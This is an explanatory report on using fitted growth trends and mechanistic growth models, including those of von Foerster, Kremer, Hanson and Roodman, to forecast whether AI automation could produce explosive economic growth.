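# Growth Models and Fitted Growth Trends as Ways to Forecast AI's Economic Impact

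## What are the two ways of using growth history to forecast AI's effect?

The history of economic growth is one of the few sources of evidence on how much artificial intelligence could change the world's output, and forecasters use it in two ways. Trend fitting estimates a pattern in past output and extends it, without modelling what caused it. A mechanistic model states the causes of growth as equations and derives the path of output from them. The equations describe how workers, machines and ideas combine to make goods, and how the proceeds pay for more machines and ideas. Economists also call trend fitting "reduced-form" and mechanistic models "structural".

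With either method, the forecast depends heavily on how far back the history goes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), quotes a passage in which Jones lists the innovations of those years, from electric light and the combustion engine to antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate, so extending that trend through the arrival of AI gives 2% again.

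Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the recent record of 2% growth with 10,000 years of world output, which has accelerated. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades. The two records measure different things, since the 2% is growth in income per person in a country at the technological frontier and the longer series is total world output. They still conflict, because income per person in the leading countries has also accelerated over the past 300 years. Davidson relies on the recent record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and gives the long record more weight as the horizon lengthens. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain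 why growth sped up and then steadied.

Forecasts for the coming years are just as far apart. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect predictions from people in the AI industry that range from growth of 10–15% a year to an economy that doubles every year. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5% a year. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups disagree even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and this may be due more to their starting beliefs than to their beliefs about AI.

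Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that pace the world economy would double in under three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, in which a year counts only if GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, such as when the world loses half its output in a disaster and regains it within a year, which would otherwise count as 100% growth.

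### Why most forecasts mix the two

Most forecasts combine the two approaches. Davidson looked at papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most use the equations of a mechanistic model, in which reinvested output adds to the stock of machines and buildings. But the modeller supplies the size of the workforce, often from United Nations population projections, and typically assumes that technology advances at a constant rate. Economists call inputs supplied in this way exogenous, and call an input endogenous when the model explains how it changes. In the long run, income per person in such a model grows at whatever rate the modeller picked for technology, so the forecast is essentially an extended trend.

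A fitted curve can have a theory behind it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted an accelerating curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE and showed that the curve is mathematically a special case of the textbook growth models that descend from Robert Solow's work in the 1950s. Roodman notes, however, that Solow treated technology and labour as exogenous, and that the accelerating curve appears only when reinvested output can increase them as well as capital.

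Mechanistic models need numbers from outside their equations. Tom Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth from equations, but they choose their simulation's parameters to match trends in AI progress. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, run several assumed paths of AI capability through one model. Depending on the path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, or growth reaches 15% a year. Most of that spread comes from the assumptions about AI, and very little from the economics.

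The assumptions about what will stay the same matter more than a forecast's label. Extending a trend assumes that the old pattern will persist, whatever produced it, whereas a mechanistic forecast assumes that its equations and parameters will persist even as something inside them changes, such as who or what does the work. A mechanistic forecast can go wrong in more places, but it has an advantage for AI because the question is what happens when one of the causes of growth changes, and a curve fitted to total output has no term for that change.

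### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays fixed. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it already is. (Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by the growth rate gives the doubling time.) Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. One equation covers both cases:

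growth rate of Y = s · Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the scale exponent. If B is zero, Y^B equals one and the growth rate stays at s, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles; if B is 0.5, it rises by about 41%. Any positive B, however small, gives hyperbolic growth, and a negative B gives growth that slows as the economy expands. Constant growth therefore requires B to be exactly zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because the result holds only at one exact value of a parameter.

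*Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes the same relationship without using B. In its data, a doubling of the world economy multiplied the amount added each year by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Exponential growth would multiply it by 2^1, so the extra 0.5 to 0.75 in the exponent corresponds to B.

Solving the equation gives the size of the economy after t years, starting from its present size Y₀:

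Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the quantity in the brackets shrinks steadily as t increases. Because the exponent outside is negative, Y grows as the brackets shrink, and when they reach zero Y is infinite. That moment is a singularity, a point at which a formula has no finite value. It falls at t = 1/(B·s·Y₀^B), and since s·Y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, the date needs only two numbers:

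years to the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman (2020) estimated B = 0.55 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. With that value and growth of 3% today, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The 3% figure is close to the International Monetary Fund's 3.1% forecast for 2026, which ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

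Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. The first takes about 19 years, and the next three take about 13, 9 and 6. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, in this case 61 years.

| GWP as a multiple of today's | Years from now if B = 0.55 | Growth rate at that point | Years from now at a constant 3% |
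|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.4% | 46 |
| 8 | 41 | 9.4% | 69 |
| 16 | 47 | 14% | 92 |
| 64 | 54 | 30% | 139 |

Nearly all the divergence comes late. The hyperbolic economy first doubles only four years before the exponential one, and explosive growth begins about seven years before the singularity. The singularity's date is also sensitive to both inputs. It is 333 years away if B is 0.1 instead of 0.55, and 91 years away if B is 0.55 but growth is 2%.

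No economy will produce an infinite quantity of anything. Solow joked about such models, in a line Roodman repeats, that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman interprets an infinity as the point where a model loses accuracy, because some factor that the modeller could safely ignore at ordinary values has become decisive. One such factor is delay. The formula treats growth as continuous, with every gain feeding back into further growth at once, but real inventions take time to spread. When the same process is calculated in yearly steps, the numbers become enormous but never infinite. The equation also has no term for energy and natural resources, which an economy sixty times the present size might well run short of.

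The values in the table are all finite, and growth of 6% or 14% could be possible even though the curve's endpoint is not. But the curve may also stop applying well before the singularity. Where it stops depends on the causes of growth, which the equation does not include.

### The production function

Mechanistic models supply those causes, usually starting from a production function, which is a rule giving output for any combination of inputs. A common one is

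Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.7 for labour's exponent, which leaves 0.3 for capital, so 10% more machines with the same workers yield only about 3% more output. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, on the reasoning that one could build a copy of every factory and staff it. The copies need no new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design at once.

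Economists call A total factor productivity, which is how much output a given bundle of inputs yields. Nobody observes it directly, so economists calculate it as the part of output that the measured inputs don't explain, and the result depends on which inputs they include. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of a model that adds a term for badly allocated resources. If better allocation explains some of the growth in output, less of that growth is attributed to ideas, and technology appears to have advanced more slowly.

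An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is always accumulable because people can spend part of what they produce on machines. Davidson argues that labour was also accumulable in societies where food was scarce, because a larger harvest supported a larger population. Labour stopped being accumulable in developed countries around 1880, when fertility fell even as incomes rose. It would become accumulable again if money could buy machines that do human work.

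The production exponent η (eta) is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in all accumulable inputs together, with technology held constant. If capital is the only accumulable input, η is 0.3 on the figures above. If labour is accumulable too, η is 1, or somewhat less if the model includes a fixed input such as land.

### The idea production function

To make technology endogenous, a model needs a second equation. Bloom, Jones and colleagues put the principle in words: economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. In their account, research productivity has been falling while the number of researchers has been rising. The idea production function makes this exact:

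dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how much technology improves per unit of time. R is research effort, which economists measure in researchers or spending, and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c · R^λ · A^(−β), where the two exponents are easier to interpret. λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at once. If λ is below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

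Setting β to zero and λ to one gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and only a growing research effort can sustain a constant growth rate. Economists call models with a positive β semi-endogenous.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. A lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology r% above its old path. The rise in effort increases R^λ by λ%, so technology starts to grow faster. But as A climbs, A^(−β) falls, and the extra growth dies away once technology reaches that higher path. Similarly, if r is 0.5, research effort that grows at 4% a year supports technology growth of 2% a year.

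The original papers use different notation. Erdil and Besiroglu write β for this report's η and φ for its β. In Jones's papers of the 1990s, φ stands for 1 − β, where β is again this report's β.

The last parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. It enters when a model treats output as the joint product of many tasks, as Jones does in slides for the Hoover Institution (2025). With two equally important tasks, performed in amounts y₁ and y₂, the function is

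Y = (½·y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If each task starts at one unit and the first rises to 100, output rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2 and tenfold when σ is 1 (the formula's limiting case, the square root of y₁ times y₂). When σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and no further increase in the first task can take it past 2 units, because the second task has become the bottleneck. The scarcest task limits output in this way whenever σ is below one. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Desktop computer owners have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

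## What do curves fitted to past growth predict, and how have they done?

Researchers fitted the equation growth rate = s · Y^B to world population decades before anyone fitted it to GWP. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so world output grew mainly because population did. Historians can use censuses from ancient Rome and China to help estimate early population. The population forecasts are also easier to judge, because the date given by the best-known one has passed.

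### A population curve with an end date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a disagreement with the usual models of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, and eventually the population levels off. People can communicate, the three argued, and a large group that cooperates may cope with nature better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. To test the idea they gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, discarding any that looked like copies of others. Then they used least squares, a method that minimises the squared gaps between a curve and the data, and obtained

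N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the calendar year. In terms of growth rates, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubles its growth rate. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

The fitted curve makes population infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the curve would run to its end, and the paper does close by discussing how to hold the average family to just above two children. But von Foerster and his coauthors took the trend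 seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have dated the singularity to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the trend looked more reliable the longer it ran.

The table compares the formula with the population series that Roodman later assembled.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
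|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 9% higher |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13% higher |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% higher |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% higher |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% lower |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 37% lower |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 67% lower |

That is a good record for forty years, and until the early 1990s the formula predicted too few people. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula started to become less accurate around 1993. After that it failed quickly. The doubling time it implies was about 30 years in 1960 but shrinks to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. When the predicted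 date arrived, world population was a little over 8 billion.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the total did. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half. Under the formula it should have kept climbing, and from about 1974 the actual rate was below the formula's. The total took almost twenty more years to drop below the curve, partly because it had started above the curve and partly because totals respond slowly when growth changes. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have concluded that the formula was working, and might even have thought its predictions slightly low. A close match between a fitted curve and the level of population or output is therefore weak evidence that the growth law behind the curve still holds.

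### Turning the singularity into a peak

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) fitted the hyperbola again with data through 2023. He found that it describes only the period from 1700 to 2000, and that a slower curve describes the millennia before. Yakovenko plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, only four years after von Foerster's date.

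Since 2000 the data have bent away from that line. To fit the bend, Yakovenko borrows a device that physicists use to stop a quantity from crossing zero. Close to 2030 the resulting formula is approximately

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The constant 32 makes almost no difference far from 2030, where the formula gives nearly the same values as the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the constant keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of going to infinity. The curve then falls symmetrically, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

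Yakovenko's peak looks too early. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and population was already 8.06 billion in 2023. At the pace of the 2010s, it would reach 8.23 billion in about two years. The evidence for the decline is weaker still, because none of the data since 1700 come from a time when world population was shrinking, and the formula is symmetrical around its peak whatever the data look like. An earlier physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had altered the same hyperbola so that population levels off and stays there. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the largest yearly increase in population at the singularity date, whereas the actual increase had already peaked by about 2000. Still, the same hyperbolic past can be followed by a rise to infinity, a plateau or a peak, and the choice among them depends on a few decades of data after population departed from the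 hyperbola.

### Kremer's regression and Hanson's growth modes

A curve that plots population against time has a singularity date built into it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer avoided this by working with growth rates. Using a population series that reached back a million years, he explained the average growth rate in each interval by the population at its start. Roodman gives Kremer's estimate of B as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for data ending in 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide. If the model is right, an estimate usually lies within two standard errors of the true value. Another of Kremer's regressions gives 1.03. Both estimates are close to the 1.01 of the 1960 formula, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because the long population series are based heavily on one another.

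*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, models world output instead of population and replaces the single smooth curve with a succession of economies, each growing exponentially at a fixed rate. A new economy starts out tiny but grows far faster than the old one and eventually becomes large enough to determine the world's growth rate, so growth accelerates in jumps. Hanson fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

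One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious counterpart in history and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. Hanson therefore replaced the sum with (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies. This is a sum when a is 1, and the transition becomes more sudden as a increases. Three exponentials were then enough to fit the data with an average error of 1.7%.

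| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy doubled about 240 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 150 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This estimate comes from only three ratios, one of which compares the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, though Hanson called it remarkably precise. The same reasoning applied to the sum of four exponentials gives a doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

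The timing is even less certain. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as some earlier mode had. In his preferred version, this put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed by the time of the revision. The four-exponential version gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

In Hanson's preferred fit, the industrial mode drew level with the older economy in 2020, which implies that world growth that year should have been about 5.5%, halfway between farming's rate and industry's. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Part of the gap arises because Hanson's data come from the economist Brad De Long, who added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods. The rest arises because growth didn't speed up, which is also why the hyperbola failed in 2004.

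### Roodman's fit with random shocks

Roodman's fit, in a paper he wrote in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, is the most careful of these. Its main innovation is how it treats chance. Von Foerster's method treats each historical estimate as a point on the true curve plus an error that has no effect on later points. But if a plague shrinks a hyperbolic economy, the smaller economy grows more slowly, which delays every later doubling. Kremer's regression starts each interval from the actual population, but it assumes the same kind of error for every interval, even though shocks have far longer to build on one another over a millennium than over a decade.

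Roodman puts the shocks inside the growth process:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over an instant dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is hyperbolic growth, as before, and δ·Y is a steady loss from depreciation (δ is negative in the fits). In the new last term, dW is a random nudge and σ sets how large the nudges are. Each nudge changes Y, which alters all later growth.

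Roodman chose this form for the random term because it gives an exact formula for the probability of any later value of GWP given an earlier one, however far apart they are in time. That suits a series whose first two entries are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. The drawback is that B now governs the size of the shocks as well as the pace of growth, and the fit may overstate or understate how random history has been. But the new method is much more precise. When Roodman simulated histories with a known B, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

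The GWP series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). Roodman fitted several versions of the series, as well as population alone. In these results, an "explosion" means the singularity, not growth above 30%.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
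| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one observation a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one a decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, one a decade after 1950 | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an infinite future possible but not inevitable. But in the preferred fit, the chance that GWP never explodes from its 2019 level is only about 1 in 10^69. In every version, the statistical test also rejects constant exponential growth over the whole period since the Stone Age. This doesn't settle whether growth has been roughly constant since 1960.

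The preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are more conjectural and human society probably worked differently before language. It uses one observation a decade because annual figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could lower the estimate of B. This is reasonable, but Roodman acknowledges that the spacing of the observations would hardly matter if the equation were correct. Using annual data delays the median explosion by 19 years in one sample and 26 in the other, so something about growth since 1950 doesn't fit the equation.

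Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the predicted date of the explosion. Roodman lowered every observation by a margin that reflects its uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds and the newest by 1%. This moved the median date from 2047 to 2050. Raising the observations by the same factors moved it to 2043. Recent data have a bigger effect. When he ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so including the next nineteen years of data moved it back by sixteen years.

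The fit to population alone has almost the same B as the fit to GWP, but its explosion comes 128 years later because population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s. Roodman also fitted GWP per person, which gives a median explosion year of 2028. That date deserves little weight, because the same equation, started from 10,000 BCE, puts the explosion before 6600 BCE.

### Where Roodman's curve misses

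To check the preferred fit, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile within the range of values the equation gives for it. If the equation is right, high and low percentiles should be equally common and appear in no particular order. Instead, there are long runs on one side. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913, the first century of industrialisation, climb steadily to high percentiles, and from 1960 onwards each observation is at a lower percentile than the last. If the equation were correct, a pattern this strong would arise less than 1% of the time.

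That test is lenient because the curve was fitted to the same observations it is tested against. Roodman therefore also ran a series of forecasts, fitting the equation each time only to earlier data and simulating 10,000 paths forward. With data through 1700, about 95% of the simulated paths had a lower GWP in 1820 than the actual $741 billion. According to Roodman's plain-language account, actual GWP was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though the fits by then included the start of the industrial revolution. The observations since 1990 are all low relative to the forecasts. So the hyperbola predicted too little growth during industrialisation and too much in recent decades. Such errors can cancel out over 12,000 years, which is why the curve appears to fit so well on a graph of the whole period, but a forecast for 2047 covers less than thirty years, and the errors have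 lasted longer than that.

The GWP forecast starts from a growth rate about twice the real one. For a hyperbola to reach its singularity on a given date, its current growth rate must be 1/(B × years left). In 2019, the predicted singularity in 2047 was 28 years away, which requires growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. Actual growth was 2.9% that year and had averaged 3.7% since 2000. This calculation ignores the random shocks, but they don't explain the gap, because Roodman's fitted equation gives expected growth of about 7% at the GWP of 2019. The same calculation for the population fit gives 1.1%, which matches actual population growth.

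The gap has widened since. In 2026, 21 years before the predicted singularity, the curve implies growth of 8.7%, while the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1%. World growth would first have to jump back to the curve, which it left decades ago, to explode in 2047. If the curve instead starts from today's actual growth, with the same B, the singularity moves to the late 2080s.

Roodman's 95% range for the explosion is 16 years on either side of 2047. The range accounts for errors in the estimated parameters but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is the larger risk on the evidence above.

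Roodman doesn't think the slowdown settles the question, however, because some earlier slow periods ended in bursts of innovation. In his series, GWP was lower in 1400 than in 1200, and a forecaster at the time could easily have concluded that growth was over.

### Steady growth as the rival forecast

The obvious alternative is to extend the steady US trend, as Jones does. Roodman puts that trend at 1.7% a year per person since 1820 and describes what it implies for the world. Even in the United Nations' high projection, world population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Poorer countries also grow more slowly as they catch up with the leaders, so world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, GWP would only double between 2019 and 2047.

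This trend has been far more reliable than any hyperbola for two centuries, but it would have been useless to a forecaster at the start of that period. Roodman uses France to represent the economic frontier over the very long run, and French income per person grew by about 0.05% a year between 1700 and 1820. Extending that rate to 2019 gives an income of $2,100 in 2011 dollars, but the actual figure was $38,900. The trend has also been steady only for income per person. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so growth in total US output slowed considerably.

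The table compares the two rules directly, using Roodman's GWP series. Each row gives two forecasts of GWP in 2019, both based on the average growth rate in the years before a given date. One forecast holds the rate constant, and the other lets it rise with the size of the economy, with B at 0.55. Actual GWP in 2019 was $74 trillion.

| Starting year | Growth rate beforehand | Forecast with constant growth | Forecast with hyperbolic growth |
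|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.5% (1700–1820) | $2.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 1913 | 2.1% (1870–1913) | $25 trillion | infinite by 2000 |
| 1960 | 4.6% (1950–1960) | $125 trillion | infinite by 2000 |
| 1990 | 3.0% (1980–1990) | $65 trillion | $90 trillion |

From 1820 both forecasts are too low by a factor of more than twenty, with the hyperbola slightly closer. Constant growth is more accurate than the hyperbola from each later date, but it is still two-thirds too low from 1913 and 70% too high from 1960. Only the 1990 forecasts are good, with constant growth 11% too low and the hyperbola 23% too high. The comparison is rough, because the result depends on which years supply the starting rate, and the hyperbola has the advantage of a B that Roodman estimated with data through 2019. Constant growth still does better for the twentieth century, but only because nothing on the scale of the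 industrial revolution happened. A forecaster in 1820 could not have learned from either rule that such a change was under way.

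## How do growth models get from AI automation to explosive growth?

Growth models can explain why economic growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating. In these models, higher output increases the inputs that produce it. For most of history this happened through population growth, as bigger harvests fed more people, who had more ideas that raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do people's work would restore the loop, and the models then predict that growth will accelerate again.

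### Ideas and increasing returns

Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a tractor can plough only one field at a time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) argues that increasing returns come from this property. If copying every factory and its staff doubles output, then doubling technology as well quadruples output.

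Developing an invention costs the same however many people use it, so a larger economy gains more from each one. But these increasing returns make growth accelerate only if rising output keeps increasing the inputs.

### When more output meant more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, sets out how this worked before industrialisation. Output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land:

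Y = A · L^(1−θ) · T^θ

Here T is land and θ (theta) is its exponent. Income per person falls as more people share the land. Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so better technology eventually supports more people at the same income. If θ is one third, which he considers a generous value, 1% better technology supports 3% more people.

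The assumption about income comes from Thomas Malthus. Ashraf and Galor (2011) describe it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* as the claim that, before the industrial era, technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population.

Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, which everyone can use, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Population grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had fitted without an economic model.

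The result still holds if ideas get harder to find. With the full idea production function, B is λ − βθ, which is positive whenever r is greater than θ. For example, if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, B falls from 1 to about 0.67. If the model also includes capital, with an exponent of only 0.1 on land, B is 0.9.

None of this implies that populous countries should be richer. Belgium, in Kremer's example, has few people but can use inventions from everywhere.

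The feedback between people and ideas is a reason to expect growth to accelerate, but whether it leads to a singularity depends on the form of the equations. Kremer adapted a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also reinforce each other. Roodman points out that growth in Lee's version can accelerate for ever without reaching infinity at any date, and that Kremer's production function brought the singularity back.

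### How falling fertility broke the loop

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration stopped. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep income per person down. People can multiply only so fast, and beyond that limit income per person rises. At high incomes people have fewer children, partly because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages and partly because education spreads. Population growth then slows, even though technology is still improving. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

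From then on, extra output led to more machines but not more people. Research effort depended on the size of the population and the share of people doing research. In the long run, technology could grow only r times as fast as research effort did.

Erdil and Besiroglu use r = 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, which means that technology grows by 0.32% a year if research effort grows by 1% a year. Income per person grows faster, at about 0.46% a year, because better technology raises output and some of the extra output is invested in more machines.

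In semi-endogenous models, the 2% trend therefore needs an explanation. With the same figures, income growth of 2% requires research effort to grow by about 4.4% a year, doubling every 16 years. Population growth alone can't provide that, and the share of workers in research can't rise above 100%. Jones argues that US growth has been well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because of better education and a rising share of people in research. He also argues that growth at the frontier could slow markedly. Davidson likewise considers stagnation highly plausible if nothing makes up for the shortfall in researchers.

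### Closing the loop with AI

If AI could do any job, money could again buy more labour, including research labour. Erdil and Besiroglu work out under what conditions this would make growth accelerate.

Suppose output becomes 1% higher and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it. The stocks of machines and AI workers eventually become 1% larger, which raises output by η%. Research effort also becomes 1% larger, which raises technology by r%, and output rises by the same percentage. The initial 1% has therefore led to a further rise of (η + r)%. If this is more than 1%, each round of the loop adds more than the last. Growth is hyperbolic when

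η + r > 1

If doubling all machines and workers doubles output, η is 1 and any positive r is enough. With r = 0.32, η only has to exceed 0.68, so the condition can hold even if fixed inputs such as land strongly limit production. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive an equivalent condition and put natural resources' share of income below 5%, which suggests an η of about 0.95.

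The same condition fits the earlier periods. Every row below uses r = 0.32, and the first row takes its land exponent of 0.1 from the version of Kremer's model that includes capital.

| Period | Accumulable inputs | η | η + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fertility decline | People and capital | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Since the fertility decline | Capital | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| With AI that can do all work | AI workers and capital | 0.95 | 1.27 |

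The value for r comes from modern research and may not apply to early farmers. Kremer's calibration implies an r of 2, largely because he counts the whole population as potential inventors. Using that value would put the first row even further above 1. The second row assumes that research effort rises with output. It no longer does so automatically, so 0.62 overstates the strength of the loop today.

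Growth is exponential only when η + r is exactly 1. At any other value, the growth rate rises or falls over time, which is why Roodman finds that steady growth essentially never occurs when every input can be accumulated.

The condition requires AI to work in production as well as research. If AI took over only research, η would stay at 0.3, and r would have to exceed 0.7. If machines also remained poor substitutes for workers elsewhere in the economy, r would have to exceed 1, according to Trammell and Korinek. In that case, with r at one third, automating all research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

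The short-run effect could be much larger. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world now. Even a temporary burst of research could matter a lot if it produced the technology to automate everything else.

### Software that improves itself

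Some forecasts involve an even smaller loop, in which AI does all the research on AI software and the stock of computers stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, therefore sets research effort equal to computing power, C, times software efficiency, A. The idea production function becomes

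dA/dt = c · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A now rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r > 1. A 1% improvement in software gives 1% more researchers, who eventually improve the software by r%. No η term makes this condition easier to meet, because the loop doesn't include building more machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed and progress slows.

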